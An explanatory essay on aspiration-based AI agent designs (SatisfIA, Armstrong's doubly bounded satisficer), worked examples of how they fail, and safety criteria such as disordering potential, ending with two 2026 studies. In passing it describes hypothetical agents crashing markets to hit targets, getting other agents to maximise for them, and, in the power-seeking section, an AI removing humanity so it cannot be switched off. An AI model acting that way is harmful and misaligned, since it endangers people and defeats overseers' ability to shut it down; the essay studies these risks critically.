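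A satisficer still has a score where higher is better. SatisfIA's agents instead track a quantity for which neither higher nor lower need be better, such as the global temperature or the number of apples in a kitchen. In the simplest design, they must make its expected total equal a target. SatisfIA's website gives the example of a climate system that must keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP.

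Hitting a target on average is easy, and by itself it makes nothing safe. An agent could toss a weighted coin and then either maximise or minimise the quantity. *Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm*, a post by the project, warns that such an agent, told to restore the pre-industrial climate, might gamble between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm in the post looks for milder actions, one step at a time:

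1. For each action, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after taking it.
2. It gives each action a target of its own, which is the overall target if that lies in the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the overall target, and one whose target is no lower.
4. It draws between the two with probabilities that make their average equal the overall target.
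5. Once it sees the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the range it can now reach.

Suppose the overall target is 4, one action can lead to at most 2, and the other leads to at least 10. If p is the probability of the second action, then

2(1 − p) + 10p = 4,

so p = 0.25, and the agent takes the first action with probability 0.75. After the first action it has to get as much as it can, and after the second as little as it can. It therefore spends the rest of the task maximising three times out of four. If some action has a range that includes 4, the agent can avoid this by simply taking that action.

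The last step adjusts the target after a chance event. In the post's example, a household robot aims for 2.5 apples on average and takes a bus that reaches the market in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy three apples or six, so boarding the bus gives an expected 2 to 4 apples, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If the robot arrives in time, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If it doesn't, the new target is 0. The average is still 2.5. The post proves that the average always matches the first target, provided that target is achievable and the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly.

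A trader with a fixed threshold crashed the market in every bad year, because no other plan could meet the threshold. Lowering the target after bad luck should help, but rescaling it can still lead to a crash, because the most extreme policies set the ends of the range. Suppose honest trading can earn between 0 and 10 in a good year and between 0 and 2 in a bad one, while a crash would earn 100 in a bad year. If both kinds of year are equally likely, the range at the start is 0 to 55. A target of 5.5 is a tenth of the way up that range, so the agent aims a tenth of the way up in each kind of year, which is 1 in a good year and 10 in a bad one. To average 10 in a bad year, it must crash the market at least 8% of the time, even though honest trading could have met the original target.

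*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once, which makes a fix possible. The extended method rescales between a few reference policies, which need not be the most extreme ones. If the reference policies trade honestly, the two targets become about 9.2 and 1.8, and the agent can meet both without a crash, but this requires someone to know which policies are honest.

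### What an exact target rules out

An exact target for expected reward limits how often an agent can choose plans with very high scores. If no plan scores below zero and the agent's expected reward is t, the probability that it chooses a plan scoring R or more is at most t/R, since a higher probability would push the expected reward above t. This limit doesn't depend on a prior. The table applies it to the original trading example, where ordinary trading scores 1, skilful trading 5 and the crash 100.

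| Design | Expected reward | Chance of a crash | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler, threshold 5 | 5.1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Target 5, skilful trading only | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| Target 5, ordinary trading or a crash | 5 | 4% | 40 |
| Sampler, threshold 6 | 100 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Target 6, skilful trading or a crash | 6 | 1.1% | 11 |
| Target 6, ordinary trading or a crash | 6 | 5.1% | 51 |

Asking for slightly too much is much less of a problem with the exact target. With a target of 5, though, the agent can be safer than the sampler or forty times as harmful, depending on which actions it picks, and the target doesn't determine which ones it picks. Like cutting off the top of the ranking, the exact target does nothing about harmful plans with ordinary scores.

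In the discussion of *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Heitzig adds that the project sets the desired probability of success well below 100%, so that meeting the target doesn't turn into maximising "through the backdoor". If an agent must have a pink car with probability exactly 0.95, and one paint job succeeds with probability 0.999, it should do nothing about 5% of the time. The agent loses little by this, because it has no use for extra certainty. If the target were *at least* 0.95, the agent would be a satisficer again.

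### Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer

Armstrong described a similar agent in 2017, in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*. His doubly bounded satisficer keeps its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. In general it won't turn itself into a maximiser of that utility, because a maximiser might exceed the upper limit. But it may still become a maximiser of something else. For example, in a world without uncertainty, it could rewrite itself to maximise a score that is 1 for outcomes inside the limits and 0 for the rest.

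Armstrong didn't think the design was directly useful, but it shows how oddly such agents can behave. Suppose the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receives whichever one it picks. If the limits on its average reward lie just either side of 1/2, it can pick at random. If they lie just either side of 2/3, it has to take the higher number nearly every time, almost like a maximiser, because 2/3 is the most it can average. For limits in between, it can take the higher number when both exceed 1/2 and otherwise pick at random. This policy averages 25/48 (Armstrong's figure of 19/48 is a slip), and Armstrong knew of no natural utility function that it maximises.

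The agent may also prefer to avoid information. Suppose its limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and a coin that has already been flipped determines whether it gets a utility of 0 or 1. Its expected utility is 0.5 before it looks at the coin and outside the limits afterwards. Armstrong notes that an agent free to rewrite itself beforehand never loses by learning more, since it could become an agent that ignores what it learns. SatisfIA's rescaling removes the problem more simply, because the target changes to 0 or 1 to match the coin's result.

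Neither design stops an agent from getting others to maximise on its behalf. SatisfIA mentions a possible rule against causing other agents to maximise, but leaves it outside the project's scope.

### The exchange over power-seeking

One reader of SatisfIA's work objected that the real problem is conflicting goals. An AI whose goal is only a few trillion paperclips might still get rid of humanity, because people could switch it off before it finished. The reader also considered quantilization a dead end, because an agent can stop well short of the extreme and still go much too far. Turner's argument that satisficers tend to seek power also came up in the discussion.

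Heitzig agreed that Turner's argument applies to satisficers and quantilizers, but said he wasn't recommending either. He said that explicit safety criteria should select the plan, not "plain randomization". Turner had also claimed that no clever scheme based on expected utility escapes these incentives. Heitzig couldn't find a formal proof of this and suspected that the claim assumed an agent that chooses uniformly at random from some set of policies.

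He was wrong about the assumption, since Turner's theorem covers maximisers too. But his conclusion holds, because a criterion such as "prefer plans that leave the agent with less power" depends on more than utility, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that uses it.

An agent outside the theorem can still seek power, and one of SatisfIA's criteria would encourage it. To keep results from varying too much, the project considers preferring actions whose target is close to the overall target. An action that keeps many options open has a wide range, which is more likely to contain the overall target. Take Pac-Man with outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0 and a target of 5. Going right always keeps 5 within reach, if necessary as an average of the two fruits, while the ghost is worth 5 in only two of the six ways to assign these values. An agent that minimised the gap between the two targets and broke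 ties with a coin toss would meet the ghost one time in six, compared with one in three for a maximiser, so by the theorem's way of counting it seeks power more than the maximiser does.

So the designers would need another criterion that disfavours power. Heitzig agrees that measures of power are an important class of criteria, but says they are hard to compute in complex environments.

Heitzig thinks the system should refuse the task of making trillions of paperclips. A critic of *My lab's small AI safety agenda* wrote that a world with 10% paperclips and nothing else of value would be no better than one full of them. Heitzig replied that people might survive losing a tenth of the world but not all of it. He describes avoiding maximisation as necessary but not sufficient for safety. The critic seems right that a limited target can still be far too large, and the algorithm does not prevent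 a person from setting such a target.

### Safety criteria as a new proxy

SatisfIA used a toy problem to work through two simple criteria meant to discourage extreme actions. In the problem, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can gather at most six a day. One criterion keeps the agent's targets away from the ends of the reachable range, and the other keeps each day's change small.

| What the agent minimises | Apples gathered each day |
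|---|---|
| Closeness of targets to the ends of the range | 6, 6, 2, then none |
| Size of each day's change | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| The sum of both | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more |

Every version gathers the maximum on at least one day. The project puts this down to criteria that look only one step ahead.

Dima and colleagues propose a more far-sighted one, *disordering potential*. It is the greatest unpredictability, measured as entropy, that the agent could cause from a given state if it tried:

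H(s) = log Σ e^(H(s, a)), summed over the actions,

where H(s, a) is the unpredictability of the world's response to action *a* plus the expected disordering potential of the next state. If every action has one certain result, e^H is simply the number of action sequences open to the agent. Keeping H low should keep the agent out of positions where a malfunction could do wide damage.

But disordering potential can be badly wrong as a measure of danger. If the results are certain, choosing among a million harmless portfolios has a far higher disordering potential than choosing whether to launch a missile. An agent that minimised this measure might also favour closing every stock exchange, because a closed market is very predictable.

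SatisfIA warns that a combination of criteria could easily leave something out and become one more misspecified objective, and Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimising any of them. They would instead sum the criteria into a penalty L and choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(−βL). They also write, with quantilizers in mind, that choosing at random among adequate actions is a useful safety measure in itself. In practice, the project is less opposed to randomness than Heitzig's reply suggests.

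SatisfIA suggests setting β so that the most likely action is K times as likely as the least likely one, for a fixed K. Each action's probability is then between 1/K and K times its probability under a uniform draw, so this is a density-ratio cap with a uniform prior over the candidate actions. Suppose harmful candidates outnumber safe ones by a thousand to one, as they did for the hard goal under a prior over all possible plans. The table shows how often the agent picks a harmful action if the criteria give the lowest penalty to every action they classify as safe and the highest to all others.

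| K | Criteria catch every harmful action | Criteria miss one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% |

Good criteria can therefore compensate for a terrible prior, which randomness alone cannot do. But when the criteria miss even a few harmful actions, raising K eventually stops helping. An agent that always took the best-scoring action could do even worse if that action were a harmful one the criteria missed.

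A sampler with a human prior, by contrast, needs no list of harms, but it repeats people's bad habits and the imitator's errors, some of which a list could forbid. Dima and colleagues' criteria include closeness to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people, but they measure it by KL divergence, which does little to restrain rare plans.

It may be better to use the criteria to reject some of the passing plans and then draw from the human prior among the rest. If the remaining plans hold a share f of the passing plans' prior weight, the density ratio is at most 1/(qf). Rejecting half of that weight at most doubles the bound on unlisted harm, and it removes every plan that counts as dangerous under the criteria. If the criteria rule out nearly everything, the bound becomes nearly useless, and the agent would do better to stop and ask for help.

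### Experiments

The project's published experiments don't test whether any of this makes agents safer. Dima and colleagues measured how long their algorithm takes to find reference policies in random decision trees, and the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. The algorithm has the advantage of needing less computation than drawing whole policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states. Dima and colleagues also mention preliminary results suggesting that agents with one quantity can learn the values they need instead of calculating them. SatisfIA has planned further tests in small simulated worlds built for safety research.

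Two papers from November 2026 study other rules for choosing with aspiration levels. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a rule that values each option by

(share of past trials) × (average reward − aspiration level)

and takes the option with the highest value. Suppose an agent has tried option A 90 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and option B 10 times, with an average of 0.8. If the level is 0.5, A is worth 0.09 and B only 0.03, so the agent stays with the familiar option that is good enough. If the level is 0.9, A is worth −0.27 and B −0.01, so it tries B. When no option can reach the level, the agent never settles, and in simulations it lost less reward if it adjusted the level to the evidence. The paper is about how animals and people choose, but the same rule would be alarming in a trader with an impossible profit target,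 which would keep returning to whatever it had tried least.

In *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) built explicit criteria into a small language model that approves or rejects actions proposed by software agents. The model scores each option on four goals, such as security and speed. Operators rank the goals, set an aspiration level for each, and add a floor that no option may fall below. If no option meets the aspiration levels, the system lowers the level for one goal that the operators chose in advance. If every option falls below a floor, the system refuses them all.

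The system with floors refused in all 80 tests where every option was destructive. So did a simpler model with an added "none of these" answer, which suggests that the floors didn't make the difference. When a safe option existed, the system with floors chose it 71% of the time and otherwise refused, while the simpler model chose it 87.5% of the time. The explicit rules helped when operators changed their priorities or floors. On one set of tests, the system followed 47 of 48 changes of priorities and 24 of 48 changes of floors, whereas the simpler model never adapted. On a second set, the system followed 15 of 30 changes of priorities and all 30 changes of floors.

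Those results favour explicit criteria when people know what they want to forbid and may need to change it quickly. They provide little evidence about hidden harm, because the floors apply to the model's own scores. An option that causes harm outside the four goals, or that the model scores too highly, can pass every floor.
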